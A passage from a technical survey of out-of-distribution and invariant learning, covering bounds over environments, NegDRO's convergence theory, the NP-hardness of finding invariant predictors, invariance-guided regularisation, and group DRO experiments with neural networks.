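If C is 2 and the risk under the reference distribution is 0.02, the risk in any permitted environment is at most 0.2. In the two-variable example with normal noise, C would be infinite for s = 100 if the reference mixed the two training environments, because X1 takes extreme values far more often at s = 100 than under that mixture.

### Environments as random draws

Dwork and colleagues instead assume that the training environments are drawn independently at random from the same population as the new ones. The number of environments then matters in the way that the number of samples usually does.

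Suppose there are N models to choose from, and a model passes in an environment if its error there is at most 0.3. A model that fails in more than a fraction γ of the population passes in all m training environments with probability less than (1 − γ)^m, so the probability that any such model passes in all of them is less than N(1 − γ)^m. With 1,000 models and 94 environments, there is at most a 5 per cent chance that any model passes in every training environment but fails in more than 10 per cent of the population. With ten environments and the same 5 per cent chance, the bound on the failure rate rises from 10 to 63 per cent, and extra samples from those ten environments don't lower it.

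For infinite classes, Dwork and colleagues define a "domain shattering dimension", g. It is the size of the largest set of environments in which the models can produce every pattern of success and failure, where success means an error below τ − α and failure means an error above τ. Suppose some model's error is below τ by a margin slightly larger than α in every environment. Then minimising the worst-case empirical risk gives a model that fails in at most a fraction of order

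(g·log² m + log(1/δ))/m

of the population. They prove a lower bound of the same form without the log² m, for a slightly larger family of environments and a stricter threshold. The dimension g is at most of order d·log(1/α), and it can be 1 for very complex models if the environments are similar enough.

ERM doesn't have this guarantee. Dwork and colleagues compare a model with an error of 0.3 in every environment to one with an error of 0 in half the environments and 0.5 in the rest. ERM selects the second because its average error is lower, at 0.25.

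Even the worst-case method may fail badly in a small fraction of environments, so the theorem does not bound the OOD risk. It is also a strong assumption that the environments are drawn at random. For example, hospitals that volunteer their data may differ systematically from those that don't.

### Two bounds for the average risk

Two papers from September 2026 claim guarantees for the average risk over environments. The average risk is easier to bound than the worst-case risk because samples from all the environments can be pooled. The estimation error is then of order √(d/(mn)), so each environment can supply fewer samples as m grows.

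Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, claims that about 1/(mε²) + d/ε samples per environment are enough. The setting is binary classification with a bounded loss and a limit on how often the two labels are almost equally likely. Each environment may have its own best classifier. The main theorem bounds how much the average empirical loss of the ERM classifier exceeds that of the environments' own best classifiers.

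The proof wrongly states that the ERM classifier has an average empirical loss no higher than that of classifiers fitted to each environment separately. The inequality goes the other way. Suppose every example has the same input, and the label is always 1 in one environment and always 0 in the other. Any single classifier then has an average error of 1/2, while the separate ones make no errors. The difference stays at 1/2 however many samples there are, whereas the claimed bound goes to zero. If all the environments share the same best classifier, the theorem is true but trivial, since ERM by definition has an empirical loss no higher than that classifier's. Zheng's bound for new environments relies on the same theorem, so the paper does not establish its sample-size rule.

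*Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?* (Zheng, 2026) studies kernel methods with a penalty on large models. The argument depends on a stability constant β, the most that a model's average empirical loss can change when one environment's data are replaced. Zheng claims that this loss exceeds its expected value by ε with probability at most exp(−2mnε²/β²). McDiarmid's inequality, which the proof cites, gives exp(−2ε²/(mβ²)) instead.

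Suppose the losses are fair coin tosses, with 100 tosses in each of ten environments, so that β is 0.1. The probability that the average exceeds 1/2 by at least 0.05 is a little less than 1 in 1,000, but the claimed bound on it is e^−500, which is far too small. The paper's guarantee for penalised learning relies on this bound, so it has the same error.

Zheng's bound for new environments has another term that does not depend on the faulty step. This term is about 2.8 times the product of the largest possible loss and the average distance between the training and target distributions, measured on a scale from 0 to 0.83. Once that distance passes 0.35, the term alone exceeds the largest possible loss. Zheng acknowledges that training cannot reduce the term, because the distance depends on target data that the learner does not have.

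## Can gradient descent find the invariant predictor when the objective is not convex?

For linear models, gradient descent can find the invariant predictor if the environments differ only in how strongly they disturb the inputs and the disturbances vary enough. Every point with a near-zero gradient then lies close to the causal coefficients, even though the objective is not convex. The guaranteed rate is slow, since halving the error takes about 16 times as many samples and iterations. Without such assumptions, even deciding whether a linear invariant predictor exists is NP-hard.

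### Two minima from two convex risks

Take the earlier pair of environments with risks 2θ² and θ² + 1. For these, the objective of minimax risk extrapolation, whose environment weights may fall to −γ, is

1 + γ − (γ − 1)θ² for θ between −1 and 1

(2 + γ)θ² − γ for all other θ

For γ above 1, the first piece peaks at θ = 0, between the two minima at −1 and 1. With γ = 3 and a step size of 0.1, gradient descent multiplies a small θ by 1.4 at every step, so it reaches about 1 in 14 steps if it starts at 0.01, reaches about −1 if it starts at −0.01, and stays at 0 if it starts exactly there.

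If the causal coefficient is 1, gradient descent from any negative starting point close to zero leads to the wrong model, and the objective does not favour either minimum. A guarantee of reaching the causal model requires assumptions about how the environments differ that rule out both the local maximum and the false minimum.

### Environments that only disturb the inputs

Negative-weight distributionally robust optimisation (NegDRO), a method from December 2024, comes with such assumptions. It comes from the same source as the two-variable example with X1 and X2, and it minimises the same objective as minimax risk extrapolation. Its contribution is a proof that gradient descent works under certain conditions. The conditions and rates given here come from its first version.

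The outcome and the inputs follow linear equations:

Y = β*·X + noise in Y

X = a·Y + B·X + noise in X + δ_e

The vector β* holds the causal coefficients, which are zero for inputs that do not directly cause Y. The vector a holds the effects of Y on the inputs, and the matrix B holds the effects of the inputs on one another. There are no causal loops. The values of β*, a and B are the same in every environment, and so is the joint distribution of the two noise terms. Hidden factors may influence both noise terms.

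Only δ_e changes between environments. It is a disturbance added to the inputs (an additive intervention) and is uncorrelated with the noise. It may change an input's mean, its variance or both. It never acts on the outcome directly, so the causal model's risk in every environment is σ², the variance of the noise in Y. In the two-variable example, environment one has no intervention and environment two adds noise of variance 3 to each input.

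The risk has a simple form under these equations. For a model with coefficients b, let v_j be the change in the model's error when δ_e disturbs input j by one unit. The vector v is zero at the causal model, where a disturbance moves the outcome and the prediction by the same amount, and it is a one-to-one linear function of b − β*. Then

R_e(b) = S(v) + v·Δ_e v

The function S is the same in every environment. The matrix Δ_e measures the strength of the intervention. Its diagonal entries are the mean squares of the disturbances, and its off-diagonal entries are their mean products. In the two-variable example, v is (b1 + b2 − 1, b2) and R_2 − R_1 is 3‖v‖², which matches the earlier formula.

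The formula excludes the example with two minima. It implies that the risks have the same value and the same slope at the causal coefficients, because v·Δ_e v and its gradient are both zero at v = 0. In the example, the risks 2θ² and θ² + 1 are equal at θ = 1, but their slopes there are 4 and 2.

### When equal risks leave only the causal model

Several models may still have equal risks if the interventions are too alike. NegDRO therefore requires some weighted average of the intervention strengths to exceed their plain average in every direction. Formally, there must be non-negative weights w_1, …, w_m that sum to one and a number λ > 0 such that, for every v,

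v·(w_1Δ_1 + … + w_mΔ_m)v − v·(Δ_1 + … + Δ_m)v/m ≥ λ‖v‖²

The user does not need to know the weights. In the two-variable example, putting all the weight on environment two gives λ = 3 − 1.5 = 1.5.

Equal risks then identify the causal model. If the risks are equal, v·Δ_e v is the same in every environment, so its weighted and plain averages agree and the left-hand side is zero. Therefore v = 0 and b = β*.

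No single environment has to disturb every input. Suppose the mean squares of the disturbances to three inputs are (3, 3, 0) in one environment, (0, 0, 3) in another and (1, 1, 1) in a third. An equal mixture of the first two gives 1.5 for every input, while the plain average of all three gives 4/3, so λ is 1/6.

The condition fails if each of three environments disturbs a different input with strength 1. The plain average is then 1/3 for every input, and no weighted average exceeds 1/3 for all three. Any model with v = (t, t, t) has the same risk in all three environments. Adding a fourth environment with no disturbance lowers the plain average to 1/4 and restores the condition with λ = 1/12. When each environment disturbs at most one input, the condition is necessary as well as sufficient.

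Krueger and colleagues' theorem on equal risks requires three environments for every input. Under additive interventions, two environments can be enough for any number of inputs, if one disturbs all the inputs more strongly than the other.

### Why stationary points lie near the causal coefficients

NegDRO divides the negative-weight objective by 1 + γm and subtracts a small ridge term:

Φ(b) = max over q of [(q_1 − c)R_1(b) + … + (q_m − c)R_m(b) − μ‖q‖²]

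Here c = γ/(1 + γm), and the weights q are non-negative and sum to one. The ridge term makes the best weights unique, which removes the kinks in the maximum, much as the soft maximum did in the convex case.

To see why this objective has no misleading flat points, set μ to zero and let γ grow. The net weights q_e − c then sum to almost nothing, so the shared part S(v) nearly cancels. What remains is

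Q(v) = max over q of the sum of (q_e − 1/m)·(v·Δ_e v)

The condition on the interventions ensures that Q(v) is at least λ‖v‖². Doubling v multiplies Q by four. Q therefore rises as a parabola along any straight line away from the causal model, so it cannot be flat anywhere except at v = 0.

Q can still be non-convex. With one undisturbed environment and two others that each disturb a different input with strength 1, Q equals the larger of v_1² and v_2² minus a third of their sum. Q is 1/3 at (1, 1) and at (1, −1), but 2/3 at their midpoint (1, 0).

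The full proof handles finite γ and positive μ in three steps. Let g be the gradient of Φ at b, let q̄ be the best weights at b, and let 2h·v be the linear part of S(v).

The first step expresses Φ through its own gradient. For a quadratic function, half the product of the gradient and the displacement gives the whole quadratic part and half the linear part. Hence

Φ(b) = ½(b − β*)·g + (σ² + h·v)/(1 + γm) − μ‖q̄‖²

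For the second step, replace q̄ by the weights w from the condition. Since q̄ maximises the bracket in the definition of Φ, any other weights give a lower bound:

Φ(b) ≥ (σ² + 2h·v)/(1 + γm) + λ‖v‖² − μ‖w‖²

Combining the two removes Φ and leaves

λ‖v‖² ≤ ½(b − β*)·g − h·v/(1 + γm) + μ

The left-hand side grows with the square of the distance from β*, while the first two terms on the right grow at most in proportion to it. The distance therefore cannot be large unless the gradient is. For some constant C,

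‖b − β*‖ ≤ (C/λ)·(σ²/(1 + γm) + ‖g‖) + C√(μ/λ)

This holds for every b, so it covers minima, saddle points and any other place where gradient descent might stop.

In the two-variable example, the inequality gives an upper bound close to the true value of b2. With g and μ both zero, it becomes 1.5·b2² ≤ b2/(1 + 2γ), so b2 is at most 0.061 for γ = 5 and 0.022 for γ = 15. The true minimisers have b2 = 0.05 and 0.02, respectively.

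### The algorithm and its step size

Each iteration has two parts. The algorithm computes the m empirical risks and finds the exact weights that maximise the bracket in Φ. It then moves the coefficients:

b ← b − η·[(q_1 − c)∇R̂_1(b) + … + (q_m − c)∇R̂_m(b)], with η = 1/(2L + 2L²/μ)

where L is the smoothness constant of the empirical risks. After T iterations, it returns the coefficients at which the gradient of Φ was shortest.

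With two environments, the weights differ by the difference in risks divided by 2μ, up to a maximum of 1. At the worst-case solution (4/5, 1/5), the true risks are 0.68 and 0.80. If μ is 0.1, the weights differ by 0.12/0.2 = 0.6, so they are 0.2 and 0.8. With γ = 5, c is 5/11, and the net weights are about −0.25 and 0.35. The step therefore lowers the risk in environment two and partly cancels the pull of environment one, which favours the spurious feature.

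In this example L is about 22.4, so the prescribed step size η is only about 0.0001, compared with 0.045 for ordinary gradient descent on the worst-case risk.

The formula for η also requires a bound on the length of the gradients, beyond the smoothness condition that NegDRO states. As with the soft maximum, the curvature from shifting weights depends on G²/μ, where G is this bound. Using L in place of G is safe only in a region where no gradient is much longer than L, and the gradients of squared error are unbounded over the whole space.

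Recording the outcome in grams instead of kilograms multiplies the coefficients by a thousand and the risks by a million, but leaves L unchanged. If we scale μ to match the risks, the weights and the largest safe step size also stay the same, but the formula gives a larger step size. The convergence rate therefore needs a bounded region or some other control on the gradients.

### How many samples and iterations the guarantee takes

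Let n be the number of samples in the smallest environment and p the number of inputs. If the noise and the disturbances have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, and n is at least of order p/λ², then with probability at least 1 − 2m·e^(−s) the returned coefficients satisfy

‖b − β*‖ ≤ (C/λ)·[σ²/(1 + γm) + √((L + L²/μ)/T)] + (C/√λ)·[√μ + ((p + s)/n)^(1/4)]

Each term has its own cause and remedy.

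| Term | Cause | To halve it |
|---|---|---|
| σ²/(1 + γm) | Weights cannot fall below −γ | About twice the γ |
| √((L + L²/μ)/T) | Stopping after T iterations | 4 times the iterations, at the same μ |
| √μ | Smoothing the maximum | A quarter of the μ |
| ((p + s)/n)^(1/4) | Finite samples | About 16 times the samples |

Reducing μ shrinks one of the two middle terms but enlarges the other, because it makes the objective more sharply curved. Setting μ proportional to L/√T makes both shrink as T^(−1/4). Halving both takes 16 times as many iterations, with a factor of 4 from the smaller μ and another factor of 4 from the smaller gradient. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.1 needs about 10,000 iterations and 10,000 samples per environment, and an error of 0.05 needs about 160,000 of each. For a strongly convex worst-case risk with exact gradients, the distance to the minimiser shrinks as T^(−1/2),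 so halving it takes only 4 times as many iterations.

The two-variable example shows that the fourth root of the sample size reflects a real difficulty. The causal model has equal true risks, but its empirical risks typically differ by about 2/√n if the noise is normal. When b1 + b2 = 1, the true risks differ by only 3·b2², so in half of all data sets a model with b2 near √(2/(3√n)) has equal empirical risks. This model also fits better than the causal one, so a strong penalty selects it. Its b2 is about 0.08 for n = 10,000 and 0.04 for n = 160,000.

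### The version without smoothing

A second algorithm drops the ridge term, which leaves kinks in the objective. It puts all the weight q on an environment with the largest empirical risk and uses steps proportional to 1/√(T + 1). The error has the same order as before, 1/(γm) + T^(−1/4) + n^(−1/4).

Choosing which iterate to return is harder in this version. Close to a kink, the gradient can be long even when the minimum is nearby, so its length no longer shows how good an iterate is. The algorithm instead computes the proximal point of each iterate b, which is the z that minimises

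Φ̂(z) + ‖z − b‖²/(2υ)

where Φ̂ is the unsmoothed empirical objective and υ is a small constant. If the proximal point is close to b, there is a nearly stationary point nearby. The algorithm returns the iterate that moves least. This check requires solving a separate small minimisation for every iterate.

### A linear system for the fully disturbed case

When the interventions meet NegDRO's main condition, an earlier method, Causal Dantzig, can find the causal model without gradient descent. The risks have equal gradients at the causal coefficients, and for squared error the gradients are linear in b. Setting the gradients in two environments equal therefore gives p linear equations in p unknowns, which Causal Dantzig solves.

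In the two-variable example, the slopes are equal when the gradient of R_2 − R_1 = 3[(1 − b1 − b2)² + b2²] is zero. This requires b1 + b2 = 1 and b2 = 0, which gives the causal model, b1 = 1 and b2 = 0. With more environments, the same approach works for a weighted sum of the risks, with almost any weights that add up to zero. When the equations are far from degenerate, the sampling error shrinks as 1/√n, which is faster than NegDRO's rate.

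The linear system breaks down if no environment disturbs some of the inputs, because it then has too few independent equations. NegDRO can still succeed there, since it looks for the lowest risk among the models with equal risks. Suppose that X1 has variance 1 in both environments and only the noise in X2 changes, from 1 to 4. The risks are

R_e = (1 − b1 − b2)² + (1 − b2)² + s·b2²

They are equal whenever b2 = 0, regardless of b1. Among these models, the causal model (b1 = 1) has the lowest risk.

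NegDRO fails in the reverse case described earlier, where only the variance of X1 changes. It selects (1/2, 1/2), which uses the spurious feature. Its success depends on the environments disturbing X2, the input that Y causes. NegDRO's weaker condition therefore requires the weighted average of the interventions to exceed the plain average only for the direct effects of the outcome, provided the weighted average is not below the plain average in any direction. But it adds the assumptions that no hidden factors affect both the outcome and the inputs, and that the disturbances to the direct effects are uncorrelated with those to the other inputs.

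The proven rates are much worse under this condition. Reaching an error of ε requires γ of order 1/ε⁴, more than order 1/ε⁸ samples, and order 1/ε²⁰ iterations. Halving the error would take 256 times the samples and about a million times the iterations. These rates may not be the best possible.

### Simulations

The NegDRO simulations used four environments and data in which X1 and X3 cause Y, while Y causes X4 and X5. One environment left inputs X1 to X5 undisturbed, and the others added normal noise, constant shifts or uniform noise to them. With all the inputs disturbed in some way and 20,000 samples per environment, the estimate's distance from the causal coefficients fell with γ, roughly as 0.09/(1 + 4γ) + 0.05. When γ was fixed at 20 and the sample size n rose from 500 to 20,000, the distance fell approximately as n^(−1/4), which matches the theory.

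A further experiment raised the number of inputs from 5 to 120, leaving every input after the fifth undisturbed. It used 5,000 samples per environment and a 30-minute time limit. Two of the competing methods, invariant causal prediction and environment invariant linear least squares (EILLS), search through sets of inputs, and the number of sets doubles with each added input. Invariant causal prediction ran out of time at 20 inputs and EILLS at 25, though EILLS was the most accurate method up to 20 inputs.

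Causal Dantzig did well with five inputs but failed with more, as expected from the missing equations. DRIG, a convex method that needs a reference environment with weaker disturbances than all the others, showed the same pattern. Only NegDRO stayed close to the causal coefficients throughout. It used a fixed γ of 20, whereas the settings for most of the other methods were chosen using the true coefficients. All the data followed the linear equations assumed in the theory, so the experiment does not test how well NegDRO works when those equations are wrong.

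### A game with bounded players

Linear regression games, a method from 2020, are another approach to invariance. Each environment is a player that chooses its own coefficient vector, and the model is the sum of these vectors. Each player tries to minimise only the risk in its own environment. At an equilibrium, no player can lower its risk by changing its own vector.

If the vectors are unrestricted, each player can move the sum to its own optimum, so an equilibrium exists only when one model is optimal in every environment. The two-variable example has no such model. When the players take turns, the sum alternates forever between (1/2, 1/2) and (4/5, 1/5), while the separate vectors grow without limit.

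Limiting every entry to the range from −W to W fixes this. Each player's risk is convex and its choices now lie in a bounded set, which is enough for an equilibrium to exist. With W = 1 and both players starting at zero, the sum takes the values

(0.5, 0.5), (0.8, 0.2), (0.5, 0.5), (0.8, 0.2), (0.6, 0.4), (0.8, 0.2)

and then stays at (0.8, 0.2). Player one wants more weight on X2 but has reached its limit, and player two cancels the excess down to its own optimum. Every exchange before that point moves the separate vectors by 0.3, the distance between the two optimal coefficients on X2. Convergence therefore takes longer when W is large or the environments are similar.

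For two environments with uncorrelated inputs and a large enough W, the equilibrium coefficient on each input is zero if the environments' optimal coefficients have opposite signs, and otherwise equals whichever of the two is smaller in absolute value. ERM's coefficient lies between the two optima, so for a spurious input the game's coefficient is never larger in absolute value than ERM's. This rule can also shrink the coefficient of a true cause too far if hidden factors distort that coefficient in one environment.

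In the two-variable example, the game's equilibrium is the worst-case solution, which keeps a coefficient of 0.2 on the spurious feature. The game avoids non-convex optimisation but shrinks this coefficient no more than group DRO does here, whereas NegDRO can bring it close to zero.

### Deciding whether an invariant model exists

NegDRO relies on its assumptions for speed as well as accuracy. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) studies the problem without them. It calls a set of inputs invariant if the best linear coefficients on that set are the same in every environment, and non-trivial if those coefficients are not all zero. Deciding whether a non-trivial invariant set exists is NP-hard even with two environments and exactly known variances and covariances, so more data cannot remove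 the difficulty.

The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3SAT into a regression problem. The puzzle is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies all of k clauses, such as "v1 is true, or v2 is false, or v5 is false". The three parts of a clause can be true or false in eight patterns, seven of which satisfy the clause. Gu and colleagues create one input for each satisfying pattern of each clause, plus one extra input. This gives d = 7k + 1 inputs, so a puzzle with 20 clauses becomes a regression with 141 inputs.

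In environment one, the inputs are uncorrelated, and each has variance 1 and covariance 1 with the outcome, so the best coefficients on any set of inputs are all 1. A set is therefore invariant only if coefficients of 1 are also optimal in environment two. Two patterns conflict if they belong to the same clause or give some variable opposite values. In environment two, two patterns have covariance 1 if they conflict and 0 otherwise. The extra input has covariance 1/2 with every pattern, and all the variances are 5d.

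Coefficients of 1 are optimal if each chosen input's covariances with the chosen inputs, including its own variance, add up to its covariance with the outcome. By the choice of those covariances, this requires

for each chosen pattern: 5d + (its conflicts with other chosen patterns) + (1/2 if the set includes the extra input) = 5d + 1/2

for the extra input: 5d + (number of chosen patterns)/2 = 5d + k/2

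The number of conflicts is an integer, so the first equation holds only if the set includes the extra input and has no conflicts. The second equation requires the set to contain exactly k patterns. Since none of them conflict, there must be one per clause, and together they give a consistent assignment that satisfies the puzzle. Conversely, every solution of the puzzle gives one invariant set.

Because the solutions match one to one, the problem stays hard even when there is at most one invariant set to find, although this version of the proof uses a randomised reduction. Approximation is also hard, because unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee predictions with a relative squared error below 1/(20d), measured against the nearest non-trivial invariant model. A finer construction raises this threshold to d^(−ε) for any fixed ε > 0.

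### Why this does not contradict NegDRO

This is a worst-case result, like the hardness of the extrapolation game, and the regressions built from puzzles violate NegDRO's assumptions. Under additive interventions, every input must have the same covariance with the causal model's error in both environments. In the construction, an input outside an invariant set has covariance 1 with the model's error in environment one, but between 34k + 5 and 35k + 5 in environment two.

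In the photograph example, an additive intervention might make the background more variable while leaving the cow's effect on it unchanged. Gu and colleagues also allow the link between cows and grass to change, the kind of shift that first motivated invariant learning. They compare methods for additive interventions to instrumental-variable regression, which estimates causal effects from variation known not to affect the outcome directly. Such methods are efficient because they rely on assumptions the user supplies.

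Three or more environments allow a partial check of the assumptions. Each pair of environments gives its own linear system for the causal coefficients, and if additive interventions disturb all the inputs by different amounts, the solutions should agree up to sampling error. If they clearly disagree, the assumptions are wrong.

Gradient methods may also do well on problems that are not worst cases. *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning* (2025) trains a model by stochastic gradient descent and an adversary by stochastic gradient ascent. It replaces the yes-or-no choice of whether to include each input with a smooth random approximation, which gets closer to a yes-or-no choice during training. Gu and colleagues report that this works well in practice but is not guaranteed to find the global minimum.

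### A convex penalty built from small sets of inputs

Gu and colleagues propose a tractable alternative called invariance-guided regularisation. It first gives every input j a score w_j, then minimises

½·(average risk over the environments) + ρ·(w_1|b_1| + … + w_p|b_p|)

where ρ sets the strength of the penalty. This is convex, because the scores are fixed before the minimisation starts.

To compute the score w_j, the method examines every set of at most k inputs that includes j, where k is now a limit chosen by the user. For each set, it measures the root-mean-square difference between the best predictions in the separate environments and the best pooled predictions. The score is the smallest of these differences, so it is zero if j belongs to at least one invariant set of at most k inputs. Scoring 100 inputs requires examining 5,050 sets for k = 2 and 166,750 for k = 3.

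The minimiser equals the causal coefficients exactly, at a finite ρ, if two conditions hold. Every true cause must belong to an invariant set of at most k inputs, and any set that includes an input correlated with the causal model's error must have different best coefficients in different environments. For k = 1, the first condition holds if the true causes are uncorrelated with one another in every environment. It can fail if the correlation between two causes changes across environments, because the best coefficient on either cause alone then changes too.

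In the two-variable example, k = 1 is enough. The best coefficient on X1 alone is 1 in both environments, so its score is zero. For X2 alone, the coefficients are 2/3 and 5/9, and the score is about 0.118. After scaling the inputs to have a pooled variance of 1, as the method requires, the solution in the original units is

b2 = (2/7)(1 − ρ/√12), b1 = 1 − b2

until ρ reaches √12, or about 3.46, and b2 = 0 from then on. The path starts at ERM, passes through the worst-case solution at a ρ of about 1.04 and ends at the causal model. Variance risk extrapolation, by contrast, needed a penalty of about 52,000 to reduce b2 to 0.02.

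For intermediate values of ρ, Gu and colleagues prove that the solution has the best worst-case performance when the covariance between each input and the outcome can differ from its pooled value by up to ρ·w_j. This limit is larger for inputs that predicted the outcome differently across the training environments. For a fixed number of inputs, the estimation error shrinks as 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors, compared with n^(−1/4) for NegDRO.

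In a test on share prices, Gu and colleagues predicted the daily returns of two property companies from the same-day returns of other large companies and the previous day's returns of all the companies. They used two 100-day periods as training environments, the next 200 days to choose the penalties, and four later 100-day periods as test environments. In the worst test period, the method with k = 2 explained on average 13 per cent of the variation for one company and 5 per cent for the other. Causal Dantzig and DRIG both did worse than always predicting zero.

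These results fit the view that additive interventions describe share prices poorly, but they are not strong evidence for it. The data had 199 inputs but only 90 sampled days from each training environment, so estimation error could also explain the failures. The comparison did not include NegDRO.

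## Do the guarantees hold for neural networks?

The guarantees hold for neural networks only in a much weaker form. Gradient methods provably reach a nearly stationary point of the worst-case risk, but that point may be far from the minimum. In addition, if a network is large enough to fit every training example, its training risk is close to zero in every environment, so group DRO has almost nothing left to improve. In experiments on image and text classifiers, group DRO consistently beat ERM on the worst environment only when strong regularisation or early stopping kept the network from fitting all its training data.

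### Small steps for the model, large steps for the weights

A network's risks are not convex in its parameters θ, but the weighted risk q_1R_1(θ) + … + q_mR_m(θ) is still linear in the environment weights q. Lin, Jin and Jordan (2019), in *On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems*, analyse gradient descent-ascent for problems of this kind. Each round makes two updates:

θ ← θ − η_θ(q_1∇R_1(θ) + … + q_m∇R_m(θ))

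q ← q + η_q(R_1(θ), …, R_m(θ)), then move q to the nearest valid weights

With equal step sizes, the model and the weights can cycle forever or diverge. Lin and colleagues make the model's step size, η_θ, far smaller than the weights' step size, η_q, so that the weights can adjust while the model changes very little.

The proof tracks the gap between R_max(θ) and the current weighted risk, rather than the distance to the best weights, because the best weights can jump from one environment to another when θ crosses a point where the two tie for the highest risk. If every gradient has norm at most G, one step on θ changes R_max by at most η_θG². The weight player's problem therefore barely changes over a block of steps, and gradient ascent keeps the gap small on average.

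To measure progress despite the kinks in R_max, Lin and colleagues use a smoothed function called the Moreau envelope, which relies on proximal points, as the unsmoothed version of NegDRO does:

M(θ) = min over z of [R_max(z) + L‖z − θ‖²]

Here L is the smoothness constant of the weighted risk in θ and q together. If z* is the minimising z, the gradient of M is 2L(θ − z*). A point θ is ε-stationary if this gradient has length at most ε. In that case, z* lies within ε/(2L) of θ, and R_max has a subgradient of length at most ε at z*. For example, if R_max(θ) = |θ| and L = 1, the gradient of M near zero is 2θ, which shrinks as θ approaches the minimum, while the slope of |θ| stays at 1 or −1.

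Lin, Jin and Jordan (2024), in *Two-Timescale Gradient Descent Ascent Algorithms for Nonconvex Minimax Optimization*, give explicit step sizes. For environment weights they are

η_q = 1/L

η_θ = the smaller of ε²/(80LG²) and ε⁴/(8192L³G²)

So η_q/η_θ is of order 1/ε⁴. The method takes on the order of 1/ε⁶ steps with exact gradients and 1/ε⁸ with gradients from single random samples. If L and G are 1 and ε is 0.1, η_θ is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁸, and moving the parameters a distance of 1 takes at least 82 million steps. In the 2019 paper's experiments, which trained small image classifiers against altered inputs, the larger step size was only 20 times the smaller.

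More complicated methods with nested loops need about 1/ε³ gradient evaluations, and the 2026 proof mentioned earlier shows that deterministic methods cannot improve on this order in the worst case. Subtracting a ridge term (μ/2)‖q‖² from the weighted risk, much as NegDRO does, reduces the ratio of step sizes to order (L/μ)² and the number of steps to order (L/μ)²/ε², but the method then finds a stationary point of the altered objective.

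The 2024 paper also gives a guarantee, after on the order of 1/ε⁸ steps, for some risks that have kinks of their own. This guarantee holds only if adding a large enough multiple of ‖θ‖² makes each risk convex. No multiple is large enough for −|θ|. Networks built from ReLU units, which output the larger of their input and zero, can have kinks of that shape, so the guarantee doesn't cover every ReLU network.

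### How bad a stationary point can be

In the two-variable example, write each coefficient as a product of two parameters, as in a very small two-layer network:

b1 = u1·v1 and b2 = u2·v2

When all four parameters are zero, the model always predicts zero, and its worst-case risk is 5, compared with a minimum of 0.80. The gradient of every environment's risk is also zero, so the point is stationary for any environment weights. If gradient descent-ascent starts there, the parameters stay at zero.

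Lin and colleagues' theorem allows this outcome. They note that finding the global minimum is NP-hard in general. Their guarantee is for an iterate drawn at random from the whole run, so the last iterate may be worse.

Reaching the global minimum would not ensure invariance either, because the worst-case solution (4/5, 1/5) still uses the spurious feature X2. NegDRO's stationary points lie near the causal model only because of its assumptions about how the environments differ.

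Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, extend group DRO to environments whose distributions are uncertain. For each environment they consider every distribution within some Wasserstein distance of the sample, meaning the lowest total cost of moving probability from one distribution to the other. Their algorithm approximates the worst of these distributions. In each round it

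1. alters every training example by gradient ascent, to raise its loss minus a penalty for the distance moved;
2. updates the environment weights as in group DRO, but with the penalised losses on the altered examples;
3. takes a gradient step on the model with the new weights.

Their convergence analysis uses the same Moreau-envelope measure of stationarity, so it has the same limitation. Part of it also assumes that every environment's weight stays above a fixed positive level. Multiplicative updates do not guarantee this, because they keep the weights positive but can bring them arbitrarily close to zero.

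### Networks that fit all their training data

Sagawa and colleagues compared group DRO with ERM on three data sets in which a spurious feature usually matches the label. Each combination of label and spurious feature is an environment.

| Data set | Label | Spurious feature | Training examples | Smallest environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Type of bird | Background | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land |
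| CelebA | Hair colour | Gender | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another | Negation words such as "never" | 206,175 | 1,521 sentences that follow and contain a negation |

They used ResNet50, a standard image network, for the first two and the language model BERT for the third, both already trained on other data. With the usual settings, networks trained with either ERM or group DRO classified at least 99 per cent of the training examples correctly, even in the worst environment, but their test accuracy in the worst environment was much lower.

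| Training | Data set | ERM, worst environment (%) | Group DRO, worst environment (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | Waterbirds | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| | CelebA | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| | MultiNLI | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| Strong weight decay | Waterbirds | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| | CelebA | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| | CelebA | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| | MultiNLI | 66.0 | 77.7 |

With the usual settings, the two methods did about equally badly on CelebA and MultiNLI, though group DRO had a clear advantage on Waterbirds. Both methods had almost reached the minimum of the empirical worst-case risk, so the failure was in estimation rather than optimisation. Waterbirds has only 56 training photographs of waterbirds on land, and a nearly perfect fit to them is weak evidence of accuracy on new ones.

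The strong weight decay was 1,000 times the default for CelebA and 10,000 times for Waterbirds. Early stopping means ending training after a few passes through the data. Both keep the model from fitting the training data perfectly, and under ERM the resulting errors fall in the smallest environments. With strong weight decay on Waterbirds, ERM's training accuracy in the worst environment fell to 35.7 per cent, while group DRO's stayed at 97.5 per cent. Stronger weight decay did not help BERT, the model used on MultiNLI, so the improvement there came from early stopping.

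Even with strong weight decay, the gap between training and test accuracy on Waterbirds was 15.4 percentage points in the smallest environment and 1.0 in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_e to each environment's risk before taking the maximum, and tuned C. This raised worst-environment accuracy from 84.6 to 90.5 per cent, but lowered average accuracy from 96.6 to 93.7 per cent.

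A simpler alternative to group DRO is to sample every environment equally often. Sagawa and colleagues tuned each method and found that equal sampling came close to group DRO on Waterbirds (88.0 against 91.4 per cent) and CelebA (83.3 against 88.9). On MultiNLI it reached 64.8 per cent, below both ERM at 66.4 and group DRO at 77.7.

They chose when to stop training by accuracy in the worst validation environment, which requires environment labels on the validation data as well. The test data came from the same environments as the training data, in different proportions, so these results don't measure transfer to new environments.

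### Why the weights stop mattering

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) explains the failure for linear models and very wide networks. The argument covers any method that takes gradient steps on a weighted average of the training losses, even if the weights change from step to step. Such methods include group DRO and ERM.

Take a linear model with squared error and more coefficients than training examples. One step is

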